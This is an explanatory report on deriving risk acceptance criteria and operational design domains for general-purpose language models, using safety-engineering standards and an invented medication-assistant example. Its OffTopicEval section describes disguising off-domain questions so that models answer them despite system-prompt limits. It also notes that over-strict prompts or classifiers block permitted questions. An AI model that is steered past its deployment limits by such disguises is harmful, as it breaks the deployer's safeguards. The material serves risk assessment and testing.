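# Setting risk acceptance criteria for general-purpose AI models that have no defined use

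## How safety engineering sets a tolerable risk, and what a general-purpose model leaves out

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule, set in advance, for when an organisation may accept a risk. Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and cars have used such rules for decades. They estimate how often one system in one setting could hurt someone and how badly, then compare the estimate with a limit. If the estimate is above the limit, they add protection or change the design and estimate again.

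General-purpose AI models fit this procedure poorly because their developers (the organisations that train and release them) supply them without one fixed use. The same model may draft advertisements, write software and answer a patient's question about a prescription, often inside products that other companies build. Some authors call these models foundation models, and many call the most capable ones frontier AI. Most of the numbers in the usual derivation come from the setting in which a system is used, but the developer has to decide on release before it knows most of those settings.

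### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC defined the common vocabulary in *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as gas under pressure or a wrong dose shown on a screen. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures.

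ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product still carries some risk. Tolerable risk, which the guide treats as synonymous with acceptable risk, is the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". The same machine may be tolerable in a workshop and intolerable in a kitchen, because an employer can control the risk through training, procedures and compulsory equipment, and a household usually has none of these. The guide's procedure therefore begins by identifying the likely users, then the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. The analysts list hazards, estimate the risk and reduce it only after these steps.

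ISO has a second, broader vocabulary for managing risks of every kind. *Risk management* (2021) defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad, and risk criteria as the terms of reference for judging how much a risk matters. The definition of risk covers both a bank's currency position and a hospital's infusion pump. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses Guide 51 as its main guide to content because Guide 51 deals with harm to people. That narrower meaning is the useful one for a decision about who may get hurt.

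The general risk management standard ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018) puts scope and context before the risk criteria, and the criteria before the assessment. Setting the criteria before the assessment guards against self-deception, since an organisation that has already seen its risk estimate can pick a limit it meets. But setting them after the context is a problem for general-purpose models, which have no defined use, because the criteria then depend on a context that someone must already have described.

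*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats a numerical limit as one of several types of risk acceptance criterion. An organisation may instead accept a risk because it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), because the system uses the best available technology, or because the people affected have consented. Numerical limits are the easiest type to follow through a calculation, and the process industries have the clearest calculation.

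### From a tolerable frequency to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, including those that run software. Its fifth part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), explains the reasoning about tolerable risk. Brown (2000) wrote it out as formulas for chemical plants in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*.

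Take a pressure vessel that could rupture. The analysts first estimate how often it would rupture with its ordinary controls and no dedicated protection. Call this frequency F(np). They then settle a tolerable frequency, F(t), for a rupture with those consequences. The consequences appear on both sides and cancel, so the required risk reduction is a ratio of two frequencies:

risk reduction factor = F(np) / F(t)

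Now add a protective function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a trip that closes the feed valve when the pressure climbs too high. The rupture gets past it only if the trip fails at the moment of need. The highest tolerable probability of failure on demand (PFD) is therefore the inverse of the ratio:

PFD = F(t) / F(np)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unprotected vessel would rupture once in five years and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The risk reduction factor is then 2,000, so the trip may fail on at most one in 2,000 demands. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times as strict as the one before.

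| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |

The trip needs SIL 3 on its own. If the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve that works independently of the trip and prevents nine ruptures in ten, the trip has to deal with 0.02 ruptures a year instead of 0.2. It then has to reduce the rupture rate by a factor of 200, so SIL 2 is enough. The valve makes the trip's target ten times easier to meet, although the trip itself is unchanged. Brown recommends several independent layers of protection for this reason, and also because the plant can then survive the failure of any one of them.

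IEC also limits the reliability that engineers may claim. They may not set the target for a single complex safety system below a probability of failure on demand of 0.00001, or below one dangerous failure in a billion hours if the function works continuously, however good the design. For an ordinary control system not designed to the standard, Brown gives a much stricter limit of 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour. Without this limit, a plant owner could assume excellent controls and argue that no protection was needed.

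The arithmetic in IEC 61508 is simple. The hard part is choosing one of its inputs, the tolerable frequency, which nobody can do without knowing who is in danger. IEC gives no figure for it but lists sources to consult, including the law, regulators' guidelines, industry standards, agreements between the parties and independent expert advice. The choice depends on how severe the injury is, how many people the hazard can reach, how often and for how long, and what those people think of it. The target is normally stricter for members of the public than for employees. Where one event could kill many people, organisations often set a separate limit, drawn as a line on a graph, that permits a lower frequency for larger numbers of deaths.

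### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers use a different standard, ISO 26262, which splits the same judgement into three ratings. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains, the standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context by society's moral concepts. The ratings apply to hazardous events, each of which combines a hazard with an operational situation. A steering fault is therefore rated only together with a situation, such as a bend at motorway speed.

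For each hazardous event, analysts rate severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) and exposure from E0 to E4, according to how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. They rate controllability from C0 to C3, according to how easily the people involved, usually the driver, can react in time to prevent harm. At C3 this is difficult or impossible. Together, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. A rating of QM, below A, means that ordinary quality management is enough. Unlike a SIL, an ASIL has no explicit risk figure. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), ISO 26262 treats risk implicitly, with the level determining which requirements and safety measures the manufacturer has to apply.

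*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for the lookup, which is to add the three digits. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For S3, the most severe injuries, the shortcut produces this grid.

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

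A fault rates ASIL D if it could kill (S3), is dangerous in a situation that arises on most drives (E4), and leaves the driver unable to do anything (C3). If the same fault is dangerous only in a much rarer situation (E2), but the injury is as bad and the driver as helpless, the lower exposure alone reduces the rating to ASIL B. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives an airbag that deploys without cause as an example of D and a brake-light failure as an example of B.

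Engineers can rate exposure because they know what people do with cars. The German carmakers' association, VDA, has gathered statistics on typical driving situations and matched them to exposure classes in a catalogue described in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). Controllability needs equally specific knowledge, because a person counts as a safeguard only to the extent that they can and do intervene. Once a vehicle drives itself, the rating generally rises to C3, since the occupant may be blind, untrained or otherwise unable to take over. In *Functional Safety Considerations for Foundational Steering Systems*, Becker, Brewer and colleagues had to divide even partly automated driving into two cases, one with an engaged driver and one without, because people find it hard to stay attentive when they are only monitoring.

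Koopman and Widen also point out that carmakers tend to judge hazards one at a time, and that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate a vehicle's total risk. A later standard for autonomous vehicles, UL 4600, highly recommends adding the risks up. This gap would be more serious for a model with thousands of uses, because each use might pass its own test while the total risk was too high.

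### Why a limit needs a unit of exposure

The best-known numerical limit comes from aviation. Koessler and colleagues report that, under 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Because the limit is per hour, a ten-hour flight is allowed ten times the risk of a one-hour flight. If failures occurred at exactly that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one every hundred years, and a fleet flying ten times as many hours would average one every ten years.

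Comparing risk limits from different industries is misleading unless their units are taken into account. Koessler and colleagues set the aviation figure beside one from the British nuclear industry, where the risk of death for a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Without units, the two numbers differ by a factor of 100,000. Dividing the nuclear limit by the 8,760 hours in a year gives roughly 11 in a billion per hour, so most of the gap comes from the difference in units. The comparison is still rough because the two limits concern different events. For automated driving, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) suggests another unit, the average distance between crashes of a given severity.

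Each of these units measures the activity that puts people at risk. For a language model, the unit could be a question, a conversation, a user-year or an hour of unattended work, and none is the obvious choice. With a limit per question, the total harm allowed grows with use. If a developer accepts one serious harm per million questions, the limit allows one harm a year when the model handles a million questions a year and 500 when it handles 500 million, even though neither the criterion nor the model has changed.

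### One model, two criteria

In a hypothetical example, a software company (the integrator) uses another firm's general-purpose model to build an assistant that answers medication questions. A pharmacy chain (the deployer) offers the assistant to its customers, who ask it 1,000,000 questions a year. The chain decides that it can accept at most one serious harm a year from the answers, so the tolerable risk is one in a million per question, or 1e-6.

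In the first arrangement a pharmacist reads every answer before the customer sees it. Call an answer dangerous if it could cause serious harm when someone acts on it. The pharmacist misses 10% of dangerous answers. Of the missed ones, 10% go on to cause serious harm; in the other cases the customer ignores the advice, or notices the mistake, or gets help in time. A dangerous answer therefore leads to serious harm with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the tolerable dangerous-answer rate is

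1e-6 / 0.01 = 1e-4, or one answer in 10,000.

The model may give 100 dangerous answers a year. The pharmacist stops 90, the other 10 reach customers, and one of those 10 does serious harm.

In the second arrangement the chain removes the pharmacist and the answers go straight to customers. Now 10% of all dangerous answers cause serious harm, and the tolerable rate falls to

1e-6 / 0.1 = 1e-5, or one answer in 100,000.

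That leaves room for ten dangerous answers a year. Suppose tests on the chain's own questions show that the model gives 50. With the pharmacist, this means one serious harm every two years, which is half the limit. Without the pharmacist, it means five a year, which is five times the limit. The developer could not have predicted whether the assistant would meet the criterion by testing the model alone, because the result also depends on whether the pharmacist is involved.

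In IEC 61508 terms, the model corresponds to the pressure vessel and the pharmacist to the trip. The standard allows a person to be part of a safety system. A 10% miss rate is a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, just short of SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level. The pharmacist therefore reduces the risk tenfold, and the chain should not count on a larger reduction.

The pharmacist may miss more than 10% of dangerous answers. That figure describes an attentive pharmacist, but this one would read at least 10,000 answers for every dangerous one if the model met its limit, which is close to the monitoring task that drivers do badly. If the miss rate rose to 30%, the tolerable rate of dangerous answers would drop to about 3.3e-5, and the model with 50 dangerous answers a year would fail even with the pharmacist reviewing its answers. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist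 catches the most harmful answers at least as often as the rest, which someone would have to check.

### What is missing when nobody has fixed the use

Take the pharmacy away and consider the developer on the day it releases the model. Several of the inputs go with the pharmacy.

| Input | Medication-question assistant (invented) | Model without a defined use |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000,000 medication questions a year | Missing: neither the number nor the subjects of the questions |
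| Controllability | One missed dangerous answer in ten ends in serious harm | Missing: the reader may be a doctor, a child or another program |
| Affected people | Customers of one pharmacy chain | Missing: may include people who never use the model |
| Other safeguards | A pharmacist who misses 10% | Missing: integrators and deployers decide on them later |
| Severity | Serious harm to a customer | Remains, for any harm the developer can name |
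| Behaviour of the model | Dangerous answers to the chain's questions | Remains, on whatever questions the developer chooses to test |
| Developer's own safeguards | Whatever the developer built in | Remains, while the developer controls access to the model |

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that the risk of general models is intractable to evaluate without a defined operating envelope because they have too many possible applications. In aviation, by comparison, regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and no regulator has a procedure for "generic" vehicles of every type. Khlaaf proposed assessing each intended use separately, within an operational design domain (a statement of the conditions under which a system is designed to work properly).

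Three years later, the difficulty remained. Ziosi and colleagues describe models that pass from company to company and are fine-tuned along the way, which makes it hard to tell users from producers or to draw the boundary of the system being assessed. They find little agreement on how to identify the people a model will affect, and they list as an open problem how to define frontier AI acceptance criteria that are meaningfully tied to harm.

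Setting one criterion for every use is "intractable", but that word is too strong for the uses a developer can foresee. Under Guide 51, the intended use of a product that comes without instructions is whatever "generally understood patterns of usage" suggest. For example, people predictably ask chatbots about their medicines. A developer that has published no intended use can still roughly estimate how many such questions to expect, assume that no pharmacist will read the answers, and derive a provisional limit. It cannot do this for uses that nobody has thought of, and it cannot count on safeguards that an integrator might not build.

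The developer could assume the worst for every missing input, which in the invented case means that nobody checks the answers and every dangerous answer causes serious harm. The tolerable dangerous-answer rate would then be 1e-6, a hundred times stricter than with the pharmacist. The IEC discusses a similar practice in its qualitative methods, where engineers set the boundaries so that a system with every factor at its worst would still be safe enough. It calls this very conservative, since very few real applications have the worst value on every factor. Holding a general-purpose model to such a limit would keep it off the market for many people who use it harmlessly or under expert supervision. The assumption also leaves the exposure unknown, and a limit of 1e-6 keeps harm to one case a year only if the number of questions stays at a million a year.

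### Random and systematic failure

The dangerous-answer rate in the example is not a property of the model, although it has looked like one so far. Its counterpart in hardware engineering, the failure rate, is a property of the component under stated operating conditions. An old distinction between two kinds of failure explains the difference.

A random failure is the breakdown of a physical part at an unpredictable time. A manufacturer that has watched thousands of relays can't predict which ones will fail this year, but it knows how many to expect. Engineers can combine such rates using the ordinary rules of probability. If two relays do the same job, each fails on one demand in 100, and they fail independently, both will fail on one demand in 10,000. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a presentation from the 61508 Association, covers the usual tools, including block diagrams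 and fault trees, which quantify random hardware failures.

A systematic failure comes from the design, specification or documentation. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design or its documents will remove it. Software failures are systematic. Khlaaf gives the example of a program in which two processes wrongly access the same variable at the same time. A second copy of that program offers no protection because it contains the same mistake. According to the IEC, duplicate channels of identical hardware work very well against random failures but do little against software errors. Using a second copy of a language model to check the first copy's answers is close to this arrangement, whereas a pharmacist checking them would at least make different mistakes.

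Since the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", the IEC standard lets engineers claim that software reaches the target for a level if they have met all the requirements attached to that level. In practice, a SIL for software describes how rigorously people built it. Khlaaf argues that this approach does not work for trained models either. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so inspecting the training code does not reveal what the model will answer, and a careful development process gives much less assurance about behaviour than it would for a conventional program. As of 2023, several of the techniques that the process relies on, such as formal verification and comprehensive testing, either did not carry over to models or had no mature equivalent for them.

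A language model's failure rate depends on the questions it receives as well as on the model itself. This is true even though a model, like a relay, can fail at random. It may answer the same question well once and badly the next time, because the software that runs it usually picks each word with some deliberate randomness. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model always gives dangerous advice about one particular pair of drugs and is faultless on everything else. At a pharmacy where one question in 10,000 concerns that pair, its dangerous-answer rate is 1e-4, exactly the limit with a pharmacist. At a specialist clinic where one question in 100 concerns the pair, the rate is 1e-2, a hundred times higher, although nothing in the model has worn out or broken. If the model went wrong on that pair only half the time, both rates would halve and the clinic's would still be a hundred times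 the pharmacy's.

Failures of this kind also tend to happen together. If a news story sends thousands of people to ask about those two drugs in the same week, they will all meet the same flaw, at every company that uses the model. An average of one serious harm a year could then mean several quiet years and one very bad week. Multiplying probabilities, which works for independent relays, would badly underestimate the chance of such a week, and a limit on the yearly average would not rule it out. A deployer worried about this would need a second limit for many harms at once, like the one that industrial plants use for events with many deaths.

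Khlaaf concludes that the novel failures of AI systems cannot be quantified the way engineers quantify failures in control equipment. But IEC writes that it may be possible to estimate the average rate of systematic failures even where their distribution is hard to predict. An average rate is enough for the pharmacy chain to begin with. It can sample its customers' real questions, have experts count the dangerous answers, and rely on the resulting rate for as long as the questions stay much the same. The developer cannot draw such a sample until someone writes down who will be asking, about what, and under whose supervision.

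## Writing an operational design domain for a language model

An operational design domain (ODD) is a written description of who will use a system, for what and under whose supervision. The idea comes from automated driving. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) quotes the definition from the engineering society SAE International, which describes the ODD as the operating conditions a driving feature is designed for. These include limits on weather, location, time of day, roads and traffic.

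An ODD makes testing manageable. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes what carmakers call the "billion-miles" challenge. The more a car does without a driver, the more situations its makers have to test. If the ODD limits a feature to dry motorways in daylight, the feature needs no tests on snow. Makers also leave out some very unlikely situations inside the ODD, provided the risk from them is low enough.

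The ODD also determines when the system has to stop. If the ODD excludes heavy rain and heavy rain starts, the car has to hand over to a driver or bring itself to a safe halt, which engineers call a minimal risk condition.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive an operational design domain from hazards, with a self-parking car as their example. They start with a failure that could hurt someone, such as not detecting a pedestrian, and trace the events that lead to it and follow from it. Each event depends on conditions such as rain, fog, light, road surface and speed, and each condition gets a unit and a range. For example, rain is light below 0.25 centimetres an hour and heavy from 0.77. They then run simulations and let an algorithm adjust the limits to match the conditions in which the car stayed safe.

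### Khlaaf's five categories

Khlaaf's 2023 proposal extends the ODD to AI systems in general. Road and weather conditions are irrelevant to a chatbot, so Khlaaf replaced them with five categories. The right-hand column shows how each category applies to the invented assistant that answers medication questions.

| Category | What assessors record | Medication assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as health, law or marketing | Human health |
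| Users and agents | Everyone involved, from end users to the people who label training data | Customers and the pharmacist |
| Vector | The part of the system where a hazard arises or spreads, such as data, model, software or interface | The chat window and the medicines database |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, language, pregnancy and race | Age, pregnancy, language and health status |
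| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data, computing power, staff or money | Customers' health records |

The category of users and agents includes nine possible roles for a "human in the loop", one of which is "warm body". Khlaaf lists them because a vague promise of human involvement hides the risks that come with it. For the pharmacy chain, "a pharmacist is involved" would be too vague, but "a pharmacist reads every answer before the customer does and can change it" is specific enough to test.

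Assessors then pick an application, go through every category and subcategory, and write an entry for each hazard they find. One of Khlaaf's entries concerns a program that looks for cancer in images of skin. The hazard is that the training data does not properly represent some groups, and the triggering event is that someone uses the program on non-white skin. The five fields contain "human health", "end user", "training data", "race" and "data". The potential effect is that the program misses a cancer or classifies it as benign.

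Assessors then give each entry a hazard risk index, which combines a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) with a frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf rates the skin-cancer entry 2B, meaning critical and probable. The assessors would next add a safety measure, such as collecting more images of dark skin, rate the hazard again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

The index is good for deciding which hazard to deal with first, but it can't serve as a risk acceptance criterion yet. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihoods to future work, so the likelihood rating of B is an illustration. The severity rating of 2 is also debatable, because category 1 includes death and a missed skin cancer can be fatal.

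Khlaaf's categories are also more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits on operation. The application and the users limit where a system may operate, much as road type does for a car. Race and assets help assessors decide where to look for harm, but they don't define when the system should stop. Khlaaf's template has no field for that, so a deployer would have to add one.

Khlaaf's argument for assessing each use separately relies on a comparison with aviation, where nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle. Regulators do, however, certify engines separately from the aircraft that will carry them. The engine maker does not need to know every route, but the certificate sets operating limits that the aircraft builder must respect. A model developer could copy this arrangement for any property that stays the same in every installation. The dangerous-answer rate changes with the questions,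 so Khlaaf's argument still holds for the pharmacy.

### Open-ended use as an operating context

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), by contrast, say in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that the context for a safety case need not be a specific use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. For a frontier model, that context will often be a wide release in which many people use the system however they like, and the developer describes it by stating who can access the model and how.

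Their sketch of such a case shows what the description might contain. Anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's servers. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to staff. The developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and software around the model, and for some additional training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must prepare a new case. The risk is unacceptable if the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or higher. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, even if it tries.

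An argument that a model is unable to cause a harm requires very little information about its use. If a model can't give anyone meaningful help with making a biological weapon, it hardly matters whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Buhl and colleagues consider only catastrophic risks, where such arguments are available. No developer can argue that its model is unable to state a wrong dose. The probability of that harm depends on how many people ask about doses and whether a pharmacist reads the answers, and describing the users as "anyone with a free account" doesn't specify either. An open-ended description of deployment is therefore enough to assess some of the same model's harms but not others.

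It is also not enough once a model has the dangerous capability. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue from safeguards then, and whether a safeguard holds depends on who tries to get around it and what access they have. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone can run a copy without the account system or the monitoring, so most of the limits on the context of use no longer apply.

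Skoglund and colleagues distinguish a restrictive ODD, which includes only the conditions it lists, from a permissive one, which includes everything except the conditions it lists. A developer that allows any use that its usage policy does not forbid has in effect written a permissive ODD. The two kinds differ most on cases that nobody thought of, which only a permissive ODD includes. The pharmacy chain can use a restrictive ODD because it sells one service.

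### Aviation's two domains

In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adapted the idea to machine learning and split it into two levels. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, including the people who use it. The ODD describes, in finer detail, the conditions for the component that contains the learned model. EASA added this lower level because a description of the whole system is not detailed enough to guide the choice of training data. The ODD also guides later monitoring of the data the model receives in service.

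EASA expects an applicant to list the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expertise, and the tasks they will perform with the system. The applicant also gives ranges for the operating conditions, and one range may depend on another. The scenarios must include degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected.

In the pharmacy, the operational domain would cover the customers, the opening hours and the pharmacist, while the model's ODD would cover the input the model receives, such as the languages, message lengths and misspelt medicine names. Keeping the two separate is useful because conditions can be outside one but inside the other. For example, a customer may type an ordinary question at nine in the evening. The question is within the model's ODD, but the pharmacist has gone home, so the system as a whole is outside its operational domain.

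None of this is ready to use for language models. The 2024 guidance leaves out reinforcement learning, which is part of how developers train chat models. A third issue of the guidance, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, adds it. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that September, EASA (2026) still listed large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers have had no further guidance on how to define these domains, and introduces a table format for them. EASA's conference paper suggests questions for authorities to put to applicants, including "What should the system not be used for?" Answering that question would improve most descriptions of AI products.

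### A domain for the medication assistant

Here is a restrictive ODD for the assistant in its first arrangement, with the pharmacist. Every entry is invented.

| Element | Inside | Outside | Response on exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Timing, storage, side effects and interactions of 400 listed medicines | Diagnosis, changes to a prescribed dose, unlisted medicines | Decline and pass the question to the pharmacist |
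| Users | Adult customers asking about their own medicines | Questions about children or pregnancy | Pass the question to the pharmacist |
| Languages | English and Spanish | All others | Offer a telephone interpreter |
| Tools | Reading the chain's medicines database | Placing orders, editing records, searching the web | Block the action |
| Autonomy | One draft answer per question, up to ten questions in a conversation | Unprompted messages, longer conversations | End the conversation and offer the pharmacist |
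| Human check | A pharmacist reads every answer first | No pharmacist on duty | Hold the answer and say when a pharmacist will be back |
| Data | A database less than seven days old | An older database | Stop answering questions about interactions |
| Emergencies | None | Signs of an overdose or a severe reaction | Show a fixed emergency message at once and alert the pharmacist |

The last column took the most thought. A car that has stopped at the roadside is usually safer than one that drives on, but a chatbot that refuses to answer may leave someone who has taken too many tablets without help. The emergency message therefore has to appear without waiting for the pharmacist, who can approve its wording in advance. Other exits from the domain require a less drastic response. An old database makes answers about drug interactions unreliable but doesn't affect advice about storing insulin,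 so the assistant can keep answering questions within a smaller domain.

A conversation can also leave the domain halfway through. A customer may ask how to store a medicine, then ask about its side effects, and mention only in the third message that the patient is four years old. The software therefore has to check each message together with the ones before it.

The limit on dangerous answers is ten times stricter without the row for the pharmacist's check. If the chain deletes that row to save money, it has written a different ODD and can't reuse its earlier decision to accept the risk. If the model's supplier also counted on the pharmacist, the row is an assumption of use, a condition that the supplier takes for granted and the chain has to confirm.

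### Enforcing the boundary

Writing "adults only" in an operational design domain does not stop children from asking the model questions. The easiest way to enforce the domain is to put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The model then has to recognise a question outside the domain and follow the instruction to decline it, and it may fail at either step.

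An input classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that labels each message before the main model answers it. Suppose that 20,000 of the chain's 1,000,000 questions a year fall outside the ODD, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but also blocks 2% of permitted questions. It stops 19,000 of the outside questions and lets 1,000 through. It also blocks 19,600 permitted questions, which make up more than half of all the questions it blocks because permitted questions are so much more common.

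Tool permissions are more dependable because enforcing them doesn't require interpreting language. If the software around the model has no function for editing a prescription record, the model can't edit one, however a customer words the request. Ordinary software can just as easily check the opening hours, the age of the database and the number of questions in a conversation.

Monitoring comes last and catches problems only after they have happened. The chain can have experts read a sample of conversations and count how many fell outside the ODD but still got an answer. It can also watch for changes in what people ask, such as a sudden rise in questions about a medicine not on the list.

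### How often models answer outside questions

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well instructions alone keep a model inside a domain. Each of its 21 system prompts turned a general model into an assistant for one purpose, such as banking or scheduling medical appointments. The prompts listed permitted and forbidden tasks and gave a fallback reply for anything else.

The team then put three sets of questions to every assistant. ChatGPT generated the permitted questions, 50 per assistant, and three people checked them. The plain outside questions were 3,351 multiple-choice items from MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge. For the disguised set, a Llama model rewrote the same items to look like the assistant's normal business while keeping the underlying questions the same. For instance, a maths problem might become a query about appointment slots. Some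 of the results in English follow.

| Model | Accepted permitted questions | Refused plain outside questions | Refused disguised outside questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
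| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |

Most of these models recognised a plain outside question, but several failed badly when it was disguised. Claude 3.5 Haiku did the opposite, which suggests that a model's performance on one kind of outside question is a poor guide to its performance on another. Lei and colleagues also combine the three rates into a single score. Qwen-3 scores 78 out of 100 even though it answered seven in ten disguised questions, so a deployer should look at the separate rates.

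One breach also made the next more likely. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, answered one disguised question, its refusal rate for further disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%. This is a good reason to end a conversation after an exit, so that the accepted question does not stay in the model's context.

Simple reminders helped some models a great deal. Lei and colleagues added a line after the user's message that told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of permitted ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 94% of disguised questions, up from 37%, but accepted only 57% of permitted ones, down from 97%. GPT-5 improved by ten points. A prompt change that helps one model can evidently make another refuse many permitted questions, so a deployer has to repeat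 the test for the model it uses.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. A more lasting limitation is that OffTopicEval tests only obvious cases. Lei and colleagues chose these on purpose, reasoning that a model that misses them can't be trusted with subtle ones. But a pharmacy's assistant would do little harm by helping a customer with algebra. The dangerous questions are just outside the boundary, such as whether to halve a prescribed dose, and OffTopicEval has none of these. Lei and colleagues say that a high score is necessary but not sufficient. With a further disguise, they also got assistants built on leading closed models to answer a coding question.

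The pharmacy chain can work out how much leakage is acceptable. If all of the 50 dangerous answers a year in the running example come from permitted questions, and the limit with the pharmacist is 100, then 50 remain for outside questions that slip through. Nobody tested the model on those questions, so the chain might assume that one in 100 answers to them is dangerous. It can then let 5,000 of the 20,000 outside questions through, a leak rate of 25%. The classifier that lets 1,000 through would result in ten dangerous answers, well below the 50 allowed.

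Without the pharmacist, the limit is ten dangerous answers a year from all sources. The same classifier's errors would account for all ten, so the assistant could make no dangerous mistakes in answering the 960,400 permitted questions that the classifier lets through.

### What happens to a guarantee outside the domain

A test result for questions inside the ODD is conditional, because it gives the dangerous-answer rate only for permitted questions and no information about questions outside the domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes building systems around this fact. The paper is about agents, meaning language models that plan and act as well as answer. Each layer of protection has a contract under which it guarantees a stated property with a certain probability if a stated assumption is true.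 The guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next.

In the paper's example, a care-home robot has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the request, the rules and ethical limits, and rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours. The second layer checks whether the actual surroundings are inside the operational design domain (ODD). Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the second layer blocks that visit. The corridor is dim but still inside the ODD, as long as the robot stays below a speed limit. The third layer controls the robot's movement and makes it wait when a resident steps into the corridor. This layer's guarantee against collisions assumes that the robot is inside the ODD, so it lapses if the robot leaves, even if the controller is working perfectly.

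The second layer can also reduce the robot's freedom without stopping it. Bensalem and colleagues describe this freedom with three settings: the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and the longest run before the next checkpoint. If conditions worsen, the layer may only tighten these settings. If the robot can't continue safely, a person takes over or the robot enters a minimal risk condition.

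For the whole system, the simplest bound uses only the probability that each layer keeps its guarantee:

P(safe) ≥ p(first) + p(second) + p(third) − 2

If each layer fails on one request in 1,000, all three work on at least 997 requests in 1,000. This bound is valid whether or not the failures are independent, because the worst case is that they never coincide. If any failed layer could produce a dangerous answer at the pharmacy chain, the three failure probabilities must add up to no more than 0.0001, the limit with a pharmacist.

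That is strict by current standards. Bensalem and colleagues report that AgentSpec, a system of rules that software enforces while an agent runs, prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of cases with coding agents. If one request in 1,000 would otherwise lead to an unsafe action and a layer misses a tenth of those, that layer fails on one request in 10,000, which is the whole allowance for all three layers.

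The probabilities are also hard to measure. Each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it, so the usual statistics for independent samples do not apply, and a new model requires new measurements. The bound still holds when safeguards share weaknesses, but if a chain uses a classifier and a system prompt to stop the same questions outside the domain, and both depend on similar language models, their miss rates can't simply be multiplied.

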